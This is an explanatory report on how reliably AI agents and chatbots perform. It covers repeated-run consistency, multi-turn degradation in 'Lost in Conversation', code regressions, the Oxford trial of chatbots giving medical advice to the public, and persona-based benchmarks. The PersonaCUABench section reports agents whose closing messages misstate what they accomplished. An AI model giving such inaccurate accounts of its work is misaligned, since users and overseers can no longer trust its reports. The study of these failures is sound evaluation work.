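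Even the airline improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.5 has a discrimination score of 0.72 on the airline tasks, but its failures amount to only about five of the 26 tasks. When the researchers set aside the attempts with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but the result for the other models hardly differed from chance.

### Severity of failures

To measure harm, GPT-4o reads the record of each attempt and looks for broken rules, such as refunding too much or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. *Compliance* is the share of attempts with no violation. For the other attempts, the researchers give the worst violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the *harm* score is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is:

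1 − (share of attempts with a violation × average weight)

An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of attempts gets a safety score of 0.975, the same as an agent that commits the most severe kind in 2.5% of attempts. Few companies would regard the two as equally safe, so the researchers report the frequency and severity of violations separately and leave safety out of the overall reliability score.

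The tracker's compliance scores range from 0.67 to 0.99, and the newest models generally do best. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violations on the airline tasks. These results depend on assessments by GPT-4o, which is much older than most of the models it assesses.

### Combining the measures into one score

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. They square the difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), average this over all attempts and subtract the result from 1.

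Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton University concludes that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy has climbed steadily. Accuracy and reliability still have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents.

Much of that correlation comes from the Brier score. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gives no indication of which tasks it will fail, yet its predictability score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents, so the overall score is less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended.

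Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* provide figures for comparing the two OpenAI models on the airline tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
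| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Attempts with no violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The failure rate fell by almost half, from 39.7% to 20.5%. The shortfall in overall reliability fell by about two-fifths, from 0.19 to 0.11, so reliability hardly lagged. However, outcome consistency barely changed, and GPT-5.5 broke rules about as often as its predecessor. The evidence that reliability lags is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

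The ranking at the top also depends on what goes into the average. The first agent on the tracker scores 0.87 and the third 0.85. If consistency covered only outcomes, and not path and cost, the third would tie with the first or score slightly higher. But the first has a discrimination score of 0.75 and the third 0.54, a large difference to anyone deciding which results to check. The overall score summarizes a trend reasonably well, but a company choosing an agent would learn more from the two or three measures that matter for its own use.

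### Why repeated runs differ: computer-use agents

The Princeton measures show how much an agent's results vary, but not why. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues looked for causes using OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it was inconsistent on roughly 42%.

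Scores on OSWorld have risen since then. Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, lists the best score as 85.4%, but that average doesn't show how many tasks the agent would solve on every attempt.

The researchers changed one suspected cause at a time and ran each task three times. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
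|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, plus a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Original, with retries after a bare "failed" message | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, with retries after specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

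The researchers first tested whether randomness in execution made the agents unreliable. When they removed random word choice from three smaller open models, two became more reliable and one became less reliable. Even then, the model UI-TARS succeeded in 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks all three times, so some of the variation must come from elsewhere. Changes to the desktop may be one source, since Claude's score fell by more than five points when the researchers changed details such as the wallpaper, cursor size and position of the dock.

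Another possible cause is that the agent picks a different strategy each time. The researchers compared an agent's successful and failed runs, wrote a plan based on them and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude worse, so giving an agent a set plan doesn't reliably help. GPT-5's average success rate rose along with its consistency, but the plans also contained information about what had worked before, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of a steadier strategy.

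The remaining possible cause was ambiguity in the task. One instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean the default for the open document or for every new one. The agent changed the open document, but the checking program checked the default for new ones. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to specify what the program would check, all three models improved. Feedback after a failed attempt helped more, but the agent could retry up to five times. The simulated user who gave the feedback could also see why the check had failed, which a real user often can't.

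Some of the gain from clearer instructions also came from changing the instructions to match a faulty checking program. In one task, a user asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen. Because of a bug, the program accepted only a document with exactly three entries, so the agent failed every time. The clarified instruction asked for three addresses instead of five, and the agent then passed all three runs.

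## Giving instructions a piece at a time: the Lost in Conversation experiment

Computer-use agents did better when researchers made the instructions less ambiguous. In conversation, people often leave out much more. A traveller may ask an airline's assistant to change a flight and mention two messages later that the new one has to arrive before noon. The first message is an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out information needed to complete the task. Most benchmarks give the model all the information at once, so they don't measure how well it handles such requests.

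In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks both in a single message and in pieces over several messages. The models did far worse when the instructions came in pieces. The study won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

### Three ways to give the same task

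Researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software (API calls), solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. They used GPT-4o to split each instruction into pieces, then checked and edited every split. The first piece gives the general goal, and each later piece adds a detail.

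Each model then received each task in three ways:

- whole, as the original instruction in one message
- as a list, with all the pieces as bullet points in one message
- in pieces, with at most one piece per message

The list is a control. Splitting an instruction changes its wording and may lose information, which could make the task harder even without a conversation. The list contains the same pieces, so a model that does well on the list but badly when given them one at a time must be having trouble with the conversation itself. The researchers also discarded any instruction whose list version scored less than 80% of the original's score. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the experiment can't measure how much rewording hurts in general.

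When the task comes in pieces, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has the whole instruction, chooses the piece that best fits the conversation so far, and rephrases it. If the assistant asks a question that one of the pieces answers, the simulated user can reply with that piece. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of them.

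### The snowball problem

One of the maths problems asks how long a boy called Jay needs to make enough snowballs for a fight. It splits into five pieces:

1. How long before Jay is ready for the fight?
2. He is fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the obvious answer is 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fifth piece adds that Jay loses two snowballs every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

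An assistant that solves the problem again from the start will probably get this right. But suppose it has already answered 3 hours and tries to adjust that answer. In three hours, 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so it answers 4.2 hours, which is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours. The assistant would have to keep adding corrections (3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + ...) to approach the right answer of 5 hours. The early answer was reasonable when the assistant gave it, but adjusting it is harder than the simple division needed to solve the problem from the start.

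### Results

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every instruction ten times in each of the three ways, simulating more than 200,000 conversations in total. On every task, every model did worse when it received the instruction in pieces than when it received the whole instruction at once. The table shows the published scores averaged across models.

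| Task | Whole | List | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| API calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Answers to the first four tasks are either right or wrong, so those scores are success rates. Captions and summaries get partial credit. Across the first four tasks, the average failure rate was 16% with the whole instruction, 19% with the list and 51% in pieces. Rewording the instruction as a list accounts for about 4 points of the increase, and giving it in pieces over a conversation accounts for about 31.

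The paper gives three different figures for the overall loss. The best supported is a relative loss of 39%. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score when the instruction was given in pieces by the score when it was given whole. These ratios average 61% across tasks and models, which is a loss of 39%. This figure is not a failure rate or a drop of 39 percentage points.

The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of only 28%, but the published scores average 67 when instructions are given whole and 40 when they are given in pieces. The introduction's figures are closer to those of strong models on single tasks, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on maths. The remaining figure, 35%, appears unexplained in one caption of the 2025 version. The caption in the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi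 and colleagues, 2026), gives 39%, so the 35% was probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft.

The scoring also favours conversations, because an assistant that receives the instructions in five pieces can make up to five attempts, and only the best one counts. A real user with five different answers wouldn't know which to believe, so the success rate in real use could be lower than these scores.

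### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become less capable or just less consistent. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs and calculated two measures:

- *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the model's best performance
- *unreliability*, the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is roughly the gap between its best and worst

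They then averaged each measure over all instructions. When the models received instructions in pieces instead of whole, aptitude fell from about 76 to 65 across the 15 models, a relative drop of about 15%. Unreliability rose from about 24 points to 50, an increase of 112%. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

This conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. When answers are either right or wrong, a model that succeeds in all ten runs of an instruction has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0 on that instruction. If it then succeeds in only three runs, its success rate falls by 70 points, but its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises to 100.

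Still, the same model often solved a task in one conversation and failed it in another, so starting again has a good chance of working. On Thinkingbox-Bench, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra mostly either solved a task every time or never solved it.

Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's word choice cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received whole instructions. But when the instructions came in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the researchers also removed the randomness from the simulated user. In practice, some variation remains with the randomness removed, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

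Few people reveal a single fact per message, so the researchers also tried splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight, so most of the increase came from splitting the instructions in two. However, these instructions were more complex than average, and splitting simpler ones might have less effect.

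The effect also depends on the kind of task. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate a document two sentences at a time, neither did noticeably worse than with the whole document at once. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues looked for causes by comparing conversations that went well with ones that went badly. They found four patterns:

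- Models answer too early. On the Python and maths tasks, they averaged 31% when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth.
- They fill gaps with assumptions. In one conversation about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four irrelevant pastries. Its final answer covered only the mini blueberry muffins and left out the rest of the total.
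- They build on their earlier attempts. Final answers in conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same task in one message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.
- They write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. API calls were the exception.

The models also made less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations were to the last batch and only 8% each to the second and third.

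These comparisons don't prove what caused the failures. For example, a model may wait longer to answer on tasks that are easier to discuss, so waiting would be correlated with success without causing it. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could think before answering, but their performance fell about as much as that of the other models. Their replies were a third longer, which may have added more assumptions.

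Tests in which the user restated the information provide better evidence. In one, the user repeated every piece in a final message and gave the assistant another try. In another, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are marked right or wrong.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 86.8 | 93.0 |
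| List | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything in a final message recovered about half of the loss, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did on the list, which contains the same information. The main difference is the conversation that came before, so that conversation must do some harm even after the assistant has all the information. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports a similar finding from replaying the test on GPT-5-mini. It compares methods that differ only in whether the assistant still sees the flawed earlier exchange, and the results are consistent with that exchange having an effect of its own.

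Repeating the instructions at the end is also hard in practice, because the user has to know that the conversation is over and that the previous answers were wrong. Warning the assistant in advance that information would arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1%. The researchers therefore recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. The user can ask the assistant to compile them first.

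### Newer models and assistants that search

All 15 models in the experiment are now old. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The loss shrank most on the Python task, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. No similar rerun seems to have been published for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

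The more recent *ToolTurns* (2026) measures how well agents handle an opening request and two follow-ups that depend on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The follow-ups are different requests, so the drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone. The model that judged the answers also didn't have access to the evidence the agent had gathered earlier, so it may have marked some good answers as unsupported.

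Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, kept the original three-way comparison but gave the assistant a search tool. They tested ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that require facts from several documents. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. When each search used everything the user had written so far, the average score fell from 43.6 when the question was given whole to 38.5 when it was given in pieces, a relative loss of 11.7%. When each search used only the latest message, the relative loss was 16.3%.

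The loss varied between models. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost 5.4 points on average, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. But Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, so its answers could be less predictable even though its average score hardly changed.

With a standard keyword search, the score was 36.5 for the whole question, 24.8 for the list, and 30.0 when the question came in pieces. Rewording the question had made the search worse, and searching again after each message recovered some of the missing documents. The list control was especially useful here because, without it, the whole 6.5-point loss between the whole question and the pieces would have looked like a failure of conversation. With HippoRAG, a search method that first picks out the names in a question, rewording lowered the score by 1.4 points and the conversation lowered it by another 3.4.

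Handa and Azad also compared only the runs in which the assistant had found every document it needed. Scores were still 11.6 points lower when the instructions came a piece at a time than when they came all at once.

### Training models to wait

If models can solve a task when they get all the instructions at once, it may be possible to train them to solve it when the instructions arrive a piece at a time. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to do this.

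Their method trains the model in two stages. The first uses example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing information and answers only when it has everything, which makes the model too reluctant to answer. In the second stage, one copy of the model receives the task as a list and another receives it in pieces. Training adjusts the second copy so that, at the final message, its probabilities for each next word are similar to the first copy's. The model thus learns from its own better performance, so no stronger model has to supply the answers.

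On maths problems, the trained models recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy they had lost in conversation and reached 92% to 100% of their original scores on the list. They also used up to 33% fewer tokens. After a little extra training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and API calls.

This is good evidence that the problem is largely habit, at least in small models. But the researchers made the training conversations with the same splitting procedure as the test, and in both, all the information arrives by the last message. A real user may never provide some of it, and an assistant that keeps waiting would then be useless.

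### Losing correct behaviour over eight turns

A conversation can also go wrong when every request is clear. Programmers often get a working function and then ask for changes, and each change can break something that worked. Software engineers call this a *regression*.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured how often models break working code when asked to change it. They gave six models 542 short Python tasks, each followed by the same seven requests, including checking for invalid inputs, accepting more types of input, adding a cache and reorganising the code. They reran the original tests after every turn, and once the code had been reorganised, they changed only how the tests called it.

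On 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the final code passed fewer of the original tests than the first version did. These figures include programs that passed just one fewer test, so they don't measure how often programs stopped working. GPT-4o's average pass rate on the tests fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%. These are older models, and Ma and colleagues ran each task only once per model.

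For five of the six models, the largest loss came at the second or third turn, when the user asked for input checks or support for more input types. The researchers classified 384 failures by hand. In 29%, a new check rejected valid inputs. In another 27%, new logic contradicted old logic. Only 21% involved forgetting an earlier requirement or part of one.

As expected, repeating the earlier requirements in every message helped only a little, raising DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 75.8% to 80.1%. Rerunning the tests after each turn, and making the model retry from the last working version if it had broken something, raised the rate to 87.9%. DeepSeek-V3 happened to start about 3.5 points higher in that run, so the fairer comparison is the drop from first turn to last, which shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. This method requires tests, which someone using a chatbot to change a booking doesn't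 usually have.

### Would real users do better or worse?

Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably underestimates the problem. Their simulated user always provides all the necessary information, never changes its mind and never gives up, and every task has a solution. In an experiment the researchers cite, real people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat included every detail only 34% of the time.

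But real users can do things that the simulated one can't. Someone who reads that Jay needs three hours may reply that the assistant left out the melting, or may have mentioned the melting at the start. The simulated user just moves on to the next piece. Real users can also restate the whole request or open a new chat, and the scores on the list suggest that this would often work. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not a direct measurement of conversations with real users.

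The underestimate is therefore plausible but unproven. The experiment shows convincingly that splitting up a task can make a model fail it, but the effect on deployed assistants depends on how often people split up their requests and how often they recover. If a quarter of requests arrived in pieces, and models failed 16% of complete requests and 51% of piecemeal ones, as they did on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the overall failure rate would be about 25%. It would be about 20% if half of the people whose piecemeal conversations failed noticed the failure and started again with a complete list, and 19% of those new attempts failed. Measuring how often people recover from misunderstandings requires real conversations, such as those on Claude.ai.

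## Chatbots tested alone and with members of the public: the Oxford medical trial

The simulated user in Lost in Conversation reveals every fact it has if the conversation lasts long enough, and it never has to act on the answer. A person with a bad headache may leave out the symptom that matters most, or read the right advice and ignore it. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much this affects results by giving the same medical scenarios to chatbots alone and to members of the public who could consult those chatbots. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while people using them did so about a third of the time.

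The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

### How the trial worked

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each giving a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). A panel of doctors decided in advance what each patient should do.

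The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, a control group, could use any method they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask a chatbot about their health may differ from people who don't.

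Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where the patient should seek help. The second answer could range from self-treatment at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers tested the chatbots alone by pasting in the full scenario and scoring the replies on the same two outcomes.

### Results

The chatbot figures below come from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, and the control group's figure for naming a condition comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

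| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | over 40% | no significant difference from people with one |

Having a chatbot didn't help people choose the right level of care, and it made them slightly worse at naming the condition, a statistically significant difference.

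Success at naming the condition fell from 95% to 35% when people used the chatbots, so nearly all of that failure arose in the interaction. On the level of care, the chatbots alone were already wrong 44% of the time, and people using them were wrong about 56% of the time. Perfect communication would have removed only about 12 points of that failure. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggested a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Models are trained on large numbers of textbooks and case reports, but on much less of the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

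The 94.9% is also a generous measure, because a chatbot got credit if it named at least one relevant condition. A reply listing five possibilities had five chances to be right, and a patient would still have to work out which to take seriously. The trial used only ten scenarios, which is a small sample of medicine however many people took part.

### Where the conversations went wrong

To get a correct answer from the chatbot, participants had to give it enough information and then pick the right suggestion out of its reply. The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% implies that these two steps together preserved only about 36% of correct answers. If the steps were equally reliable, each preserved about 60%. These estimates are rough, since some participants would have recognised the condition without help.

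The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found problems in how information passed both from participant to chatbot and from chatbot to participant. In one, a participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The scenario described gallstones, but the participant had left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency that would probably have pointed to them.

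Other participants gave enough information but didn't use the chatbot's answer. A family doctor who worked on the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the relevant diagnosis, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. The chatbots made their good suggestions harder to use by mixing them with bad ones. They also misread some details and sometimes gave false information.

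About half of the mistakes appeared to be user error, according to The Star. That share probably comes from the 30 conversations, which would give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 68%. Calling these mistakes user error is also debatable, because participants couldn't know which details would change the diagnosis, and a doctor wouldn't expect a patient to know. Bean argued that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

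### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding in the space around the brain. Both consulted GPT-4o.

The first wrote that they had a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, water and over-the-counter painkillers, and a visit to a doctor if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Following that advice could have been fatal for a real patient with this condition.

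The second participant wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, couldn't concentrate, had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light. They asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the symptoms could indicate meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Bean commented that "very small words make very big differences", but the second participant's "suddenly" also gave GPT-4o better evidence, because a headache that reaches full strength at once is a warning sign of bleeding. The first participant's request was underspecified. GPT-4o could have filled the gap with one question about how the headache started, but it gave its advice without asking. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light justified more concern than GPT-4o showed.

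### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers also compared the participants' results with two kinds of test that don't need human participants: medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients. Neither predicted how well people would do.

An exam question removes both handovers between user and chatbot. The question writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in clinical language, and the test ends when the model answers. A model can score highly without having to find out that a headache came on suddenly, or to make the word "emergency" stand out among six other suggestions.

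A simulated patient converses with the chatbot, but it is a language model that has been given the scenario. It can repeat a relevant detail accurately whenever the chatbot asks, and it processes the whole reply, so it is unlikely to overlook a diagnosis in the fourth paragraph the way some participants seem to have done.

### Objections to the trial

The participants weren't ill, and Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could bias the result either way. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to remember a written description, and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. But real patients play down symptoms, panic, or fail to mention a medicine because they don't see its relevance. The Oxford participants left out some important details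 even though they had them in writing.

The participants also had little or no training in how to question a chatbot. Training might have improved their results, but most of the public has none either, so the trial's conditions were close to ordinary use.

A more serious objection is that the models are old. They were state of the art in late 2024, when the researchers ran the trial, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the one that participants used. A spokesperson told The Star that newer models make far fewer mistakes on health questions and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Better medical knowledge alone couldn't have helped much with naming conditions, since the old models already scored 95%, but more follow-up questions might have helped.

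*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how newer models handle a patient's first message. Doctors wrote four cases that each open with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The researchers ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026.

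In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency. But the questions often came in the same message as the advice, so a patient reassured by the first few paragraphs might never have reached them. In the vomiting case, none of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

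Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask questions first, correct any dangerous plan, recommend a level of care and write a summary for the doctor. With this instruction, no model gave early self-care advice in any of the 12 runs. The instruction was less effective at getting models to ask the right questions, since only one of the three now asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The experiment used four cases and no real patients, so it can't give a failure rate, but it shows that much of this behaviour depends on an assistant's settings and not only on its model.

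Chatbots released since the 2024 models also seem to misjudge urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The service recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. The test used written cases and involved no members of the public, so it supports the trial's finding that chatbots misjudge urgency on their own, but it can't show whether people still miss out on good advice when they talk to a chatbot themselves.

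### Later studies with real users

Some studies from 2026 found that people did better with an AI tool, though none repeats the Oxford comparison with a current chatbot. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 adults in the United States held 866 conversations in Google's health app. Some used an agent that Google had designed to prepare patients for an appointment. It gathered background, helped them list questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The rest used a chatbot running on the same model with minimal instructions.

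The specialised agent did significantly better in ratings by participants and by clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading. Both versions used the same model, so the improvement must have come from the design of the assistant. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so the plain chatbot could have been better or worse than no help.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that tracked what patients intended to do and what care they sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The care patients seek is closer to the outcome that matters than an answer about an invented patient. But a symptom-assessment platform can control which questions it asks, so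 the result may not apply to a general chatbot that lets the user direct the conversation.

*SymptomAI* (2026) tests that difference directly by randomly assigning 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom assessment in the Fitbit app. Some versions asked follow-up questions, and one let the user guide the conversation. The main measure is whether the correct diagnosis is among the assistant's top five. This covers the first handover but not the second, because a user can still overlook the correct diagnosis in the list.

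Google has also tested a chatbot with patients seeking care. It took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

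The closest match to the Oxford design is a Chinese trial that compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial's results don't seem to have been published.

### PersonaCUABench: the same task from different people

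Trials with real people are slow, and the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. Two benchmarks from October 2026 instead use simulated users with different backgrounds and habits, which are meant to make them more realistic.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 tasks for computer-use agents, such as sending a job offer or comparing products on several websites. They created 44 personas in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. A language model playing the persona gave the agent each instruction in that person's words instead of the original, and answered the agent's questions.

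Nine models each attempted every task five times, once with the original wording and once for each of four personas. The score is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, not a success rate. The average score fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with a persona, a relative drop of 36%. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. The score was 0.504 for the expert persona and 0.402 for the older adult persona.

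In 1,230 runs, a model scored lower than it did with the original wording, and the researchers looked for the main cause of each drop.

| Main cause | Share of lower-scoring runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user asked for but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned a requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
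| The agent ignored a requirement that the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

Runs in which the user asked the agent to stop aren't really failures. In one, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, so the agent prepared the offer and stopped. The checking program marked the run as a failure because no offer had gone out, but the simulated user rated it five out of five. Counting all 138 such runs as complete successes would raise the average for personas only to about 0.49, still a loss of 28%.

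The largest category is harder to interpret because each model tried each version of a task only once. Some of the 59.9% probably reflects the ordinary variation between attempts seen on Thinkingbox-Bench, rather than a failure to understand a particular user.

Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its score on persona requests, which fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, agents asked fewer than one question per four runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. An extra question helps only if the agent can identify what is missing, which the models in the vomiting case also had difficulty doing.

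### Completed tasks and dissatisfied users

After each run, the simulated user rated the result from 1 to 5 and judged whether the task was done. When an agent met every requirement of a persona's task, the user gave it the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for tasks in their original wording. In about a quarter of the fully successful persona runs, the user gave a rating of 3 or lower.

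The simulated users also accepted work that had failed. Of 800 failed attempts to take an action on a website, such as making a booking, they judged 56% to be done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. In some of these attempts, the agent had stopped as users had asked, but agents also gave inaccurate reports. The closing message didn't match the result in 26% of the lower-scoring runs on action tasks and 45% of those on tasks that involved finding information.

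Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, looked more closely at users whose tasks succeeded. They ran 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, maths tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. They scored the task separately from the user's needs, such as wanting a hint instead of a full solution. They counted a need only if the user had expressed it and the assistant had a chance to respond.

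The assistant left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet in 43.8% of the 4,594 coding conversations where the program passed its tests and the user had expressed at least one need. The share was 22.3% for a persona who wrote like a detail-minded professional and 66.7% for one who wanted plain language. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and worked through an example to the correct answer, but explained one subtraction incorrectly. The user had asked for the walkthrough to understand that kind of step.

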